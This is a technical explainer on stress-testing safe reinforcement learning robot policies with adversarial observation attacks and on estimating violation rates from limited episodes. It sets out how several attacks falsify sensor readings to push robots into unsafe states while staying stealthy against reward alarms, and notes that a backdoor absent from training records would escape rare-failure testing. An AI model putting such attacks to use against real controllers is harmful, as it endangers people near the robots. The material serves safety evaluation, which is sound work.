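A tester can rarely compute the worst-case cost of a robot with continuous sensors. If the delivery robot has 60 distance sensors and the tester tries only three values for each, there are 3⁶⁰ (about 4 × 10²⁸) false observations to check at a single step. Each false observation also changes where the robot goes next, which changes which ones would do the most harm later. Testers instead run the strongest attacks they can find and measure the cost.

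An attack of this kind gives a lower bound on the worst-case cost, because for any permitted adversary ν

J_c(π, ν) ≤ max over ν′ of J_c(π, ν′).

If one attack raises the mean cost to 60 and the budget is 25, the policy fails regardless of the results of other attacks. If the attack raises the mean cost only to 10, the policy could still fail, because a stronger attack might raise it to 600. After several attacks, the highest mean cost is the best lower bound on the worst-case cost. The tester should repeat the attack that produced it in new episodes, because the highest of several noisy averages tends to be too high.

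The worst-case cost can't fall as ε grows, because the adversary can always use less than its full allowance. A lower bound on that cost at one ε therefore also holds at every larger ε. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, an attack on a simulated drone raised the mean cost to 54.8 at ε = 0.05 but only to 43.2 at ε = 0.10. Apart from sampling error, the worst-case cost at 0.10 must be at least 54.8, so the attack at 0.10 did not reach the worst case.

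### What each attack maximises

Liu and colleagues compared five attacks, which differ in how the adversary picks the false observation s̃ from the permitted ball B(s):

- Random noise: every s̃ in B(s) is equally likely.
- Maximum action difference (MAD): the s̃ that most changes the policy's action probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL[π(·|s̃) ‖ π(·|s)].
- Adaptive MAD (AMAD): the same choice as MAD in risky states, where the cost critic's estimate V_c(s) is above a threshold, and the true observation everywhere else.
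- Maximum cost (MC): the s̃ with the highest predicted cost, Σ_a π(a|s̃)Q_c(s, a).
- Maximum reward (MR): the s̃ with the highest predicted reward, Σ_a π(a|s̃)Q_r(s, a).

In the last two formulas, the false observation affects only the choice of action. The critic still uses the true state s, because the robot is actually in that state.

Suppose the delivery robot is driving along the right-hand edge of a hazard zone, and the adversary can choose between three position readings:

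| Reported position | What the robot does | Predicted cost | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Drives straight on | 2 | 50 |
| 10 cm too far right | Steers left through the edge of the zone | 9 | 54 |
| 10 cm too far forward | Stops, as if it had reached the drop-off point | 1 | 20 |

If stopping would change the robot's commands the most, a MAD adversary makes the robot stop, which lowers the cost. MC and MR adversaries both make it steer left.

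When readings are continuous, the adversary searches B(s) in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the quantity it is maximising. Liu and colleagues used up to 200 such steps for MC and MR, which took less than 10 milliseconds per observation. The search can stop at a local peak and miss a higher one elsewhere in the ball.

A deeper limitation of the MC attack is that Q_c predicts the cost of acting on one false observation and then receiving correct ones for the rest of the episode, but the attack continues at every step. Suppose a hazard zone starts 10 cm to the robot's left, and one false reading can move the robot only 1 cm. Ten false readings in a row that each move it left would put it in the zone. But the robot would correct a single 1 cm error at the next step, so Q_c is the same for every false reading and the adversary can't use it to choose one.

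With an exact critic and a complete search, the MC attack never lowers the discounted cost, but it may fall well short of the maximum. In a problem with finitely many states, a tester could reach the maximum by re-estimating Q_c under the attack, choosing new false observations, and repeating until nothing changes. A policy that stays within budget under an exact worst-case attack does so under every permitted disturbance. Liu and colleagues claim to prove the same for the MC attack, but they treat this one-step attack as if it were exact.

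### Effectiveness and stealthiness

Liu and colleagues score an attack by how much it changes cost and reward. Its effectiveness is the added cost, and its reward stealthiness is the added reward:

J_E = J_c(π, ν) − J_c(π), and J_S = J_r(π, ν) − J_r(π).

An attack is effective if J_E > 0 and stealthy if J_S ≥ 0. On Car-Run, where a car drives fast between two boundaries, the MR attack scored about 184 for effectiveness and about 64 for stealthiness. An effective attack doesn't necessarily push the cost over budget. For example, AMAD raised the car's cost from 0.16 to 3.7, still within the limit of 5. To decide whether a policy passes, the tester should compare the budget with the cost under attack, not with the increase in cost.

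Stealthiness does not account for increases in reward because, Liu and colleagues argue, operators usually set alarms only for poor performance. A car that arrives late looks faulty, but it is hard to decide how early an arrival must be to look suspicious. On Car-Run, however, an alarm for unusually high reward would have worked well. Without an attack, the car's reward averaged 561 with a standard deviation of about 1. Under attack, it earned 625, nearly 60 standard deviations above that average.

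Jiang, Liu and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, instead call an attack stealthy if the falsified readings show at least as much progress towards the goal as the true ones. This definition suits a warehouse that monitors the robot's own position log. The definition based on true reward is more relevant if staff count the parcels that arrive.

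### Why raising reward causes violations

Tempting policies earn more reward than the best policy within the cost budget, so they must exceed the budget. The same reasoning applies to an attacked robot, because the adversary and the policy together act as a single policy that determines the probability of each action in each true state. If an MR adversary raises the reward above the constrained optimum, the mean cost must exceed the budget, even though the adversary never used the cost critic. With a small ε, however, the adversary may not be able to increase the reward at all.

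Liu and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy spends its whole budget whenever a tempting policy exists. Take the two-route robot, which earns 30 on the fast route with 50 unsafe steps or 20 on the slow route with none. Suppose someone claims that the best policy under a budget of 25 takes the fast route in 30% of episodes, for a reward of 23 and a mean cost of 15. The robot could follow this policy in 5/7 of episodes and always go fast in the other 2/7. Its mean cost would be

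(5/7) × 15 + (2/7) × 50 = 25,

and its reward would be 25 instead of 23. The same trick improves any policy that leaves part of the budget unspent, so no such policy is optimal. The proof lets the robot draw a policy at the start of each episode, and it applies to the mean cost, not to every episode.

An optimal policy therefore has no margin, and any attack that adds to its mean cost puts it over the cost limit. But this doesn't explain why the trained car failed so badly, since its mean cost was only 0.16 against a limit of 5. A margin of about five unsafe steps is little protection against an adversary that acts at all 200. Driving further below the speed limit might have helped more. The car earned reward for speed and probably drove just below the speed limit, where a small error could push it over.

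### Attacks on policies without a defence

Liu and colleagues tested three simulated robots: a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant". On the Run tasks, each robot had to move fast between two boundaries without exceeding a speed limit. On the Circle tasks, it had to follow a circle that extended beyond the safe area. The researchers trained each robot five times on each task with PPO-Lagrangian and a cost limit of 5, then ran each policy for 50 episodes per attack. Episodes lasted up to 100 steps on Drone-Run, 200 on the other Run tasks and 300 on the Circle tasks. The table gives the mean cost per episode for policies not trained against attacks.

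| Task | ε | No attack | Random | MAD | AMAD | MC | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.05 | 0.16 | 16.7 | 0.04 | 3.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 0.025 | 0 | 20.5 | 48.3 | 1.8 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 0.025 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 65.6 | 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 0.05 | 1.3 | 29.6 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.025 | 4.6 | 14.3 | 42.0 | 29.0 | 24.1 | 20.0 |
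| Ant-Circle | 0.025 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 67.4 | 80.6 |

All six policies stayed within the limit without an attack and went far over it under the MC and MR attacks. Four also exceeded it under random noise. A tester should try random noise first, because it needs no knowledge of the policy and almost no computation, and a policy that fails under it has already failed the worst-case constraint.

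Liu and colleagues designed AMAD as a stronger version of MAD, but it caused more cost than MAD on only three of the six tasks, and on Ant-Circle the difference was negligible. On Drone-Run, AMAD caused a cost of only 1.8, compared with 48.3 for MAD. Even random noise caused more cost than AMAD on three tasks. AMAD disturbed only the riskiest tenth of states, which may be too few to do much damage.

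The MR attack caused more cost than the MC attack on Ant-Run, Car-Circle and Ant-Circle. An adversary maximising cost could have used the same false observations as the MR adversary, so the true maximum cost on Ant-Run is at least the 121 reached by MR, not the 66 reached by MC. On Drone-Circle, MAD caused more cost than either. The practical MC attack can therefore fall short of the true maximum, and a tester who runs only MC may pass a policy that another standard attack would show to be unsafe.

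MR also doesn't reliably raise reward, which is its aim. It raised reward on four tasks, but reward fell from 447 to 296 on Car-Circle and from 707 to 122 on Drone-Circle. The adversary could have kept the original reward by leaving the observations unchanged. On Car-Circle, MR still caused the highest cost of the five attacks, but the argument about tempting policies can't explain this, because the car earned less reward.

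The ranking of the attacks also depends on how the policy was trained. The table below gives mean costs on Car-Circle for four training algorithms.

| Training algorithm | MC | MR |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| FOCOPS | 31.3 | 48.9 |
| CVPO | 98.0 | 51.5 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 112.5 | 43.5 |

Liu and colleagues think that an attack's strength depends heavily on the accuracy of its critic. This may explain the pattern, since SAC-Lagrangian and CVPO learn the critic Q_c as part of training. PPO-Lagrangian doesn't need Q_c, so they had to train it specially for the attack. They also tried mixtures of the MC and MR objectives but found no weighting that was clearly best.

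The results don't support testing safety with an attack that minimises reward. On Car-Run, such an attack cut reward from 561 to 497 and safety cost to zero. On Ant-Run, it cut reward from 703 to 498 and safety cost from 1.3 to 0.03.

Jiang and colleagues found an exception in Cart-Pole, a task in which a cart must balance a pole without leaving the centre of its track. The reward in this task measures little besides safety. At ε = 0.03, the policy failed in every run against an adversary trained to reduce reward, but succeeded in 54% of runs against an attack aimed at safety. The older attacks, which target reward, are good safety tests when reward and safety nearly coincide.

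### Attackers with different knowledge

Jiang and colleagues measured attacks by the share of 500 runs that ended in a safety violation. Each run stopped at the first violation or when the robot reached its goal. Their attack first searches for the action that would bring the system closest to an unsafe state at the next step, then for a false observation that makes the policy take that action. The strongest version uses the policy and a model of the environment, while the weakest has access to neither, so the attacker trains substitutes.

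These are the unsafe-episode rates for PPO-Lagrangian policies on two Safety Gym tasks at ε = 0.15:

| Attack | PointGoal | CarCircle |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 12.4% | 10.4% |
| MR | 20.9% | 22.2% |
| MC | 23.6% | 54.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues, no access | 19.8% | 22.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues, full access | 72.6% | 65.8% |

The full-access attack did much better than MC, but this doesn't show that it is a better method, because Jiang and colleagues ran MC, MR and MAD without access to the policy, using substitute networks. MC had a higher violation rate than their own no-access attack in 31 of the 32 combinations of task, training algorithm and ε. The extra knowledge therefore probably accounts for much of the full-access attack's success. They describe the full-access attack as suboptimal because it plans only one step ahead, so 72.6% is another lower bound.

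The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* had only recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a simulator of the task. The tests covered four tasks from the same suite that Liu and colleagues used, with policies they had released, and one driving task on MetaDrive. With three values of ε per task, this made 15 conditions. The attack caused more cost than every form of random noise, the only other attacks with no access to the policy, in 12 of them. At the largest ε shown for each task, the mean costs were:

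| Task | No attack | Attack from recordings |
|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 1.14 | 124.80 |
| CarRun | 0.10 | 256.62 |
| DroneCircle | 0.16 | 54.82 |
| DroneRun | 0.00 | 256.14 |
| MetaDrive | 0.01 | 11.93 |

The main comparison covered a broad range of tasks but used only one policy per task, so it provides limited evidence about each task. These costs are also not directly comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, because the Run episodes lasted up to 300 steps instead of 100 or 200, and ε was usually larger.

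Random noise caused a higher mean cost than the attack in the other three conditions (CarRun at ε = 0.05 and DroneRun at 0.05 and 0.10). On DroneRun at 0.10, the attack caused a mean cost of 65.6, while random noise caused 128.8 in a separate test of 20 episodes. Random noise is therefore worth testing even when a much more sophisticated attack is available.

The same paper's experiment with a physical robot shows that relying on a critic alone to guide attacks can make a robot seem much safer than it is. An attack that followed the policy's cost critic drove the robot off the track in 3 of 10 runs, compared with 17 of 19 for the attack based on recordings and all five for an attack that used both the recordings and the policy itself. The critic's predictions hardly changed within the permitted range of disturbances, and following them mainly made the robot slow down.

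### Episodes that end early

A strong attack can raise the cost per step and still lower the total cost, because it ends the episode sooner.

In DroneCircle, for example, as ε increased from 0.01 to 0.20, the drone's cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. At 0.264 per step, a full episode of 300 steps would have cost about 79, but few episodes lasted that long. Because episodes ended early, the total cost was lower at ε = 0.10 than at 0.05. The paper's main graph stops at 0.05 for this task and, according to the text, total cost stops rising after that. A reader who saw only total costs at larger ε might have concluded that the drone coped better with larger errors.

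The tester should therefore report the per-step violation rate and the share of episodes that ended early, along with the total cost. Averaging the rates of individual episodes, instead of pooling all their steps, would give a flight that crashes after ten steps as much weight as one that lasts 300.

Neither cost measure includes a crash unless the cost function does. In the MetaDrive task, only steps above 10 km/h add cost. Collisions and leaving the road end the episode but add no cost. A car that stayed below 10 km/h and hit a wall at step 50 would have an episode cost of zero.

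For the physical robot, the experimenters counted every remaining step after it left the track as a violation. A robot that drove perfectly for 93 steps of a 300-step run and then left the track would score 207/300, or 69%. Without this rule, it would score zero. The rule penalizes crashes heavily, but a score of 69% could come from a robot that crashed after 93 steps or from one that exceeded its speed limit for most of the run. The paper also gives the number of exits, which separates the two cases.

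### Low reward and low cost

A collapse in reward can make an attacked policy look fairly safe. On Drone-Circle, Liu and colleagues recorded these averages:

| Attack | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 707 | 4.6 |
| Random | 659 | 14.3 |
| MAD | 265 | 42.0 |
| AMAD | 635 | 29.0 |
| MC | 153 | 24.1 |
| MR | 122 | 20.0 |

MC and MR caused a lower cost per episode than AMAD, even though AMAD left most observations unchanged. But the drone also lost about 80% of its reward under MC and MR, so it was hardly flying the circle. It probably crashed in many episodes, as it did in the other paper's tests on this task. A cost of 24 would mean 0.4 per step if episodes averaged 60 steps, but 0.08 if they lasted the full 300. The table of results gives no episode lengths, so we can't tell whether MC was a weak attack or a very destructive one.

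A stable reward doesn't show that the robot is safe either. On MetaDrive, the car earned 256.5 without an attack and between 246.7 and 255.8 with one, while its mean cost rose from 0.01 to as much as 11.93. On DroneRun, the drone's reward under attack rose from 829 to 964 as ε grew, and its cost rose from 8.68 to 256.14. The paper cites this as evidence that reward can hide a loss of safety. However, the drone earned 1,137 without an attack, so an operator who knew that figure would have noticed the drop at every ε tested. The tester should compare the reward under attack with the reward without one, not only with the reward under weaker attacks.

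### Discounted training and undiscounted tests

Liu and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.995 but reported undiscounted costs for whole episodes. Ten unsafe steps at the end of a 300-step episode have an undiscounted cost of 10 but a discounted cost of only about 2.3, so a policy could meet a limit of 5 in training and exceed it in testing, even without an adversary.

Discounting also affects which attack the tester finds. For example, at the start of an episode, an adversary might be able to send the delivery robot either through a nearby hazard for 10 steps or onto a route that leads to 60 unsafe steps from step 500 onwards. With γ = 0.99, the first option has a discounted cost of 9.6 and the second only 0.3, so an MC adversary would choose the first and miss the one that breaks the budget of 25. With γ = 0.999, the figures are about 10 and 35, so it would choose the second.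 A tester can train a separate cost critic for the attack with a discount factor closer to 1, although its predictions are harder to learn because they reach further into the future.

### What means and standard deviations leave out

Liu and colleagues give the mean and standard deviation of episode cost for each attack. In extreme cases, these determine the over-budget rate. Under the MC attack, the car on Car-Run had a mean cost of 184 and a standard deviation of 0.67 over 250 episodes. If even one episode had stayed within the limit of 5, the standard deviation would have been at least 11, so every episode must have been over budget.

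For most results, the over-budget rate could be almost anything. On Car-Circle under MAD, the mean cost was 4.91 and the standard deviation 24.06. Each step costs at most 1, so an episode costs at most 300. Two very different sets of episodes would match these figures:

| Episode cost | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% |
| 5 | 59% | None |
| 6 | None | 49% |
| 300 | 0.65% | 0.65% |

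Fewer than 1% of episodes exceed the cost limit of 5 under the first policy, compared with half under the second. Both policies have a mean cost within the limit, and a reader can't distinguish them using the published mean and standard deviation. The tester has to count the episodes that exceed the limit to find the violation rate.

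## Estimating a violation rate from a limited number of episodes

To estimate a violation rate, the tester fixes the attack (or leaves it out), runs the policy for n episodes, and marks each one safe or unsafe. If k episodes are unsafe, the estimate is k/n. This works for both the unsafe-episode rate and the over-budget rate, as long as the tester decides beforehand which of them "unsafe" refers to.

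If the episodes are independent and each has the same probability p of a violation, then k follows a binomial distribution and the tester can calculate an exact limit on p. The 95% upper limit p_U is the rate at which k or fewer violations would turn up only 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, i) p_U^i (1 − p_U)^(n−i) = 0.05, with i running from 0 to k.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i episodes out of n. A tester who always follows this rule sets the limit below the true rate in at most 5% of tests. A two-sided interval usually allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so five violations in 100 episodes give an interval from 1.6% to 11.3%.

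### When every episode is clean

With no violations, the sum has a single term, (1 − p_U)^n = 0.05, so

p_U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n. The textbook error formula, 1.96 times the square root of p(1 − p)/n with the observed rate in place of p, gives zero here, as if 50 clean episodes proved the policy perfect.

| Clean episodes | 95% upper limit on the rate | Published test of this size |
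|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | Liu and colleagues, for each policy and attack |
| 100 | 3.0% | Tetteh and Fleming, for each policy |
| 128 | 2.3% | *CRAX* |
| 500 | 0.6% | Jiang and colleagues, for each attack |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | |

In *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also measure the unsafe-episode rate over 100 episodes by default. Tests this small can't support a claim that a policy is unsafe in fewer than one episode in a thousand.

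Fifty episodes are too few even for the warehouse that wants at most 5% of episodes to include an unsafe step, because the upper limit on the violation rate is 5.8% even if all fifty are clean. The tester needs 59 episodes with no violations, 93 with one, 124 with two, 153 with three or 181 with four. Good policies are more likely to pass the larger tests. A policy with a true rate of 1%, a fifth of what the warehouse allows, has only a 55% chance of completing 59 episodes without a violation, but about a 96% chance of having four or fewer in 181.

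The tester has to choose one of these plans in advance. A tester who runs 59 episodes, sees a violation, continues to 93, sees another and continues to 124 gives the policy several chances to pass, so the error rate is no longer limited to 5%.

Small tests are much more useful when rates are high. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks*, the physical robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under the attack based on recordings and in 3 of 10 under the critic-based attack. The exact 95% intervals are 67% to 99% and 7% to 65%. They don't overlap, so 29 runs were enough to show that the recording-based attack was stronger, but too few to estimate precisely how much stronger.

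### Errors in mean cost and tail cost

The usual standard error of a mean cost is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of episode cost and n is the number of episodes. Liu and colleagues report a mean cost of 4.91 and a standard deviation of 24.06 over 250 episodes of Car-Circle under the MAD attack. The standard error is therefore about 1.5, and a rough 95% interval runs from 1.9 to 7.9, so the true mean could be on either side of the cost limit of 5.

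That formula is unreliable when most of the cost comes from rare disasters. The policy that costs 1,000 in 1% of episodes and nothing in the rest has a true mean cost of 10, but in 37% of 100-episode tests no disaster happens, and the tester reports a mean of 0 with a standard error of 0. The binomial limit is more reliable. After 100 clean episodes, the unsafe-episode rate could still be as high as 2.95%. Since an unsafe episode can cost up to 1,000, the mean cost could be as high as 29.5, which is over the budget of 25. To rule out a mean above 25 without assuming that violations cost less than the maximum, the tester needs 119 clean episodes.

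Tail cost is even harder to estimate, since the worst 10% of 100 episodes is only ten values, as Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge. Suppose those ten costs are 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 80, 100, 150, 200 and 270, which average 100. Replacing the 270 with another 20 would lower the average to 75.

The estimate also tends to be too low. A policy that incurs a cost of 100 in 10% of episodes and nothing otherwise has a true tail cost of 100. A test of 100 episodes may include only seven bad ones, which gives an estimate of 70, but a test with thirteen bad ones still gives 100. Over many tests, the estimate averages about 88 and never exceeds the true value. A tail cost estimate slightly under budget is therefore weak evidence that a policy is tail-safe.

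Tetteh and Fleming test every policy on 100 episodes that start from the same random seeds. This is a good way to compare two policies, because both get the same layouts. But if the 100 layouts happen to be easy, every policy looks safer than it is, and repeating the test with the same seeds won't reveal the error.

### Five policies are not one policy

Liu and colleagues' five policies per task, with 50 episodes each, are not equivalent to 250 trials of one policy, because violation rates can differ between policies. Suppose four of the policies never violate the constraint and the fifth does so in half of its episodes. The pooled rate is 25 in 250, or 10%, with a binomial interval of about 7% to 14%, which contains none of the five policies' rates.

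Let τ² be the variance of the true rates between training runs, K the number of runs and m the number of episodes for each. The variance of the pooled rate is then

τ²/K + (average of p_j(1 − p_j))/(Km),

where p_j is the rate of run j. Running more episodes shrinks only the second term. In the example, treating the five rates as five observations gives a standard error of 10 percentage points, against 1.9 from the binomial formula.

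The error that matters depends on the claim. A company that will put one policy on its robots should run all 250 episodes on that policy, because the other four are irrelevant. A researcher who claims that a training method produces safe policies needs more training runs, and 20 runs with 50 episodes each would give better evidence than five runs with 200 each.

Violation rates can vary widely between runs. On one task in Zhang and colleagues' work on ADRC Lagrangian methods, the violation rate during training was 72.3 ± 25.0% for the standard PID method and 47.1 ± 21.6% for their own. If these are standard deviations over five runs, as the paper's training curves suggest, the difference of 25 percentage points has a standard error of about 15, so the result favours their method but is not conclusive.

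With three runs, even the estimate of the spread is uncertain. Tetteh and Fleming report a tail cost of 597 ± 425 for SAC-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah, where 425 is a standard deviation calculated by dividing by the number of runs. Dividing by one less, as is usual for a sample, raises it to about 520. A conventional 95% interval for the method's average tail cost would then run from far below zero to almost 1,900, which is too wide to be useful.

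They avoid some of this problem by calling a method safe only if every run is tail-safe. That rule gets stricter as runs are added. A method whose runs are safe 90% of the time has a 73% chance of passing with three runs and a 59% chance with five. Their algorithm failed on the one task where they gave it five runs. Even a method that passes with three runs could still produce unsafe policies more than half the time, because the 95% lower limit on its share of safe runs is 37%.

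The best way to report variation between runs is to give the violation count for each one, such as 0/50, 0/50, 0/50, 0/50 and 25/50, since readers can't recover these counts from an average. If the developers then pick the run with the best record for deployment, they should test it again, because its good record may be partly luck.

### Picking the worst attack after the fact

The same kind of luck affects attacks, in the opposite direction. Suppose a tester runs five attacks for 50 episodes each, and every attack has a true violation rate of 10%. The highest of the five observed rates will average about 15%, so a tester who reports it will overstate that attack's violation rate by about half on average.

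To fix this, the tester can choose the attack on one set of episodes and run it again on fresh ones, with new layouts and random seeds. Any tuning of the attack, such as setting its number of search steps, should also use only the first set. If new episodes are hard to collect, the tester can keep the original ones and use a higher confidence level for each attack's upper limit. With five attacks, a 99% limit for each gives at least 95% confidence that all five limits hold. An attack that causes no violations in 100 episodes then has an upper limit of 4.5%, compared with 3.0% at 95% confidence.

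Fresh episodes correct the estimated violation rate for the chosen attack, but they don't establish that it is the worst attack. If an untried attack would cause violations in 40% of episodes, the corrected 10% is accurate for the chosen attack but understates the worst-case rate. Because the worst-case rate is at least as high as the chosen attack's rate, the lower limit for the chosen attack also applies to the worst case, but the upper limit does not.

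### Finding rare failures on purpose

Estimating a violation rate by counting failures is very slow when failures are rare. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) proposed a faster method that still gives a valid estimate. They looked for the starting situations in which an agent was most likely to fail, tested those more often, and corrected the estimate for the extra testing. Their adversary could only choose among situations the agent might ordinarily meet, and could not falsify the agent's observations. A tester can use the same method to measure the violation rate under a fixed attack by treating the policy and the attack as one system.

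The obstacle is that an agent which rarely fails provides few examples to learn from. Uesato and colleagues took their examples from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and failed more often:

1. During training, record the starting situation of each episode, how far training had got, how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions, and whether the episode failed.
2. Train a network on these records to predict the probability of failure, f(x), from starting situation x for the finished agent.
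3. Draw ordinary starting situations and keep each one with probability √f(x).
4. Run the finished agent from the situations that remain. A failure from x counts as 1/√f(x), and a success as 0.
5. Average these values over the episodes, then multiply by the average of √f over a large number of ordinary situations. This last step is cheap because it needs only the network.

Suppose 1% of warehouse layouts are hard and the delivery robot fails in 4% of them, while it fails in 0.01% of the others. Its true failure rate is about 0.05%, so an ordinary test of 10,000 episodes would contain five failures on average. A tester with an accurate predictor keeps each layout with probability √f, where f is its predicted failure rate, which is 0.2 for a hard layout and 0.01 for an easy one. Hard layouts then make up 17% of the test, and 10,000 episodes contain about 68 failures. To correct for the oversampling,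 the tester weights each failure by the average of √f over all layouts, 0.0119, divided by that layout's √f. A failure on a hard layout therefore counts as about 0.06 and one on an easy layout as 1.19, which keeps the expected total at five. The standard error falls from 45% of the true rate to 24%, about the same as in an ordinary test three and a half times as long.

This is importance sampling, a much older statistical technique. If p(x) is the ordinary probability of a situation and q(x) is its probability in the test, each failure gets weight p(x)/q(x). The estimate is correct on average as long as q(x) is above zero for every situation in which the agent can fail. The square root comes from minimising the variance, which depends on the sum of p(x)²f(x)/q(x) and is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x).

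Uesato and colleagues tried the method on a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over.

| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, ordinary testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of 3, ordinary testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of 3, importance sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

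Measured in episodes, the typical speed-up for finding a failure was 198 times for the car and 3,100 times for the humanoid, but for estimating the rate it was 14 and 34 times. The search figures are medians over five agents, and the estimates had to fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. Finding a failure requires only one bad situation, so the search tried the one with the highest predicted risk among 1,000 or 10,000, while an estimate of the rate has to cover every kind of failure. Measured in hours, including the time to train the predictor, the search was 27 times faster for the car and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

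The humanoid trained for just under 300,000 episodes, so an ordinary test as long as its entire training would still have had about a 7% chance of containing no failures. (An appendix to the paper puts the chance of no failures in 2/p episodes above 50%, but its own formula gives about 14%.) Another experiment compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. In ordinary testing, 36 of them tied with no failures. Importance sampling picked out a version that was more than three times as reliable as one chosen at random from the tied versions. This was not the last version, because reliability did not improve steadily during training.

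The main weakness is that the predictor can miss a kind of failure. Suppose it gives the hard warehouse layouts a failure probability of one in a million instead of 4%. They then make up only 0.1% of the test, and in two out of three tests, the 10,000 episodes include no failure on a hard layout. The tester would then estimate a rate of about 0.01%, which is five times too low, and would see no sign of a problem in the results. In the remaining tests, a single failure with a huge weight raises the estimate to 0.11% or more. The method is still correct on average, but that is little help to someone who runs only one test.

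Uesato and colleagues argue that predictors trained on weaker agents usually overestimate risk. They also suggest running an ordinary test alongside and using its result if several failures occur, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. The method still depends on weak and strong versions of an agent failing in related ways. A backdoor that responds to a pattern absent from training would not show up in the records.

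### Rare-event methods since then

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reweighting but finds failures with a risk score trained on the current policy's own runs. The method uses the score mainly to pick situations for further training, then corrects for the selection. The score only ranks situations and is not a true probability, so the method mixes in some ordinary sampling to give every situation some chance of being picked. The paper warns that the weights can still become very large, especially if the test alters disturbances at every step and multiplies the corrections together. Over the delivery robot's 1,000 steps, a 1% correction in the same direction at each step compounds to a factor of about 21,000.

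Language models have the same difficulty, because each word fragment they produce is a random step. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) keep the prompt fixed and alter the model's weights until it produces the rare output more often. They then reweight each output by its probability under the original model. For one family of simple events with probabilities below one in ten million, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation used to alter the model. With 128 samples on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. They could check these results because they chose events whose true probabilities they could estimate independently. Nobody has such a check for a real catastrophe, and Yang and colleagues note that an altered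 model may concentrate on the failures that are easiest to find.

An estimate that is correct on average still needs a margin of error. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) gives one for importance sampling that is guaranteed to hold for a finite number of samples, not only as the number approaches infinity.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a cost that the next episode will probably not exceed. The tester runs 100 episodes and takes the 96th-lowest cost. If the next episode is exchangeable with the first 100, meaning that their order carries no information, its cost exceeds this value with probability at most 5%. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the cost distribution.

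The 5% is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, including the 100 test episodes, so it is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. If exactly four of the 100 episodes go over the budget of 25, the 96th-lowest cost is within budget, but this does not establish with 95% confidence that the over-budget rate is below 5%. The exact binomial 95% upper limit is 8.9%.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses the method to decide when a robot handling a bottle should switch to a fallback controller. The guarantee limits the chance of accepting a movement that causes a spill, assuming the runs are exchangeable. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) extends the method to whole runs of a given policy, with independently drawn starting states. The simplest way to do this is to divide the permitted error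 among the steps. For the delivery robot, 5% over 1,000 steps leaves 0.005% per step, and a conformal limit that strict requires at least 19,999 test runs. The paper therefore also considers a more efficient limit that treats each run as a unit.

Exchangeability fails when someone changes the policy or attacks it. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) handles policy changes by adding a margin to the conformal threshold in proportion to the size of the change. Its guarantee depends on knowing how strongly the change can affect the run. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) instead adjusts its threshold as errors occur. It guarantees a limit on the long-run proportion of steps at which a predicted safety bound fails, so a long safe period can offset a cluster of errors in one episode.

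None of these guarantees transfers from ordinary episodes to attacked ones. A tester can calibrate a conformal limit under one fixed attack, but that limit applies only to that attack.

### From a rate to exposure

A rate per episode can sound reassuring until someone multiplies it by the amount of use. If each episode independently has probability p of a violation, the chance of at least one in m episodes is

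1 − (1 − p)^m.

If the violation rate is 1% per episode, the chance of at least one violation in 100 independent episodes is 63%. At a rate of 0.1%, it is just under 10%. To keep this chance below 5%, the rate must be at most about 0.05%, and a tester would need roughly 5,800 episodes without a violation to show that with 95% confidence.

If a test of n episodes has no violations, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate p satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The data are therefore still compatible with a 95% chance of at least one violation in another n episodes.

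Dependence between episodes changes the chance of seeing at least one violation. Suppose a training method produces a safe policy four times out of five and otherwise produces one that violates the constraint in 5% of episodes. The average violation rate is 1%. If episodes were independent, the chance of at least one violation in 100 episodes would be 63%, but for a newly trained policy it is 20%, and an unsafe policy will have about five violations. The expected number of violations is the number of episodes times the average rate in both cases, so it is the safer figure to quote when episodes may not be independent.

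A rate measured under attack is conditional on the attack. If a fraction a of episodes come under attack, the overall rate is

a × (rate under attack) + (1 − a) × (rate without attack).

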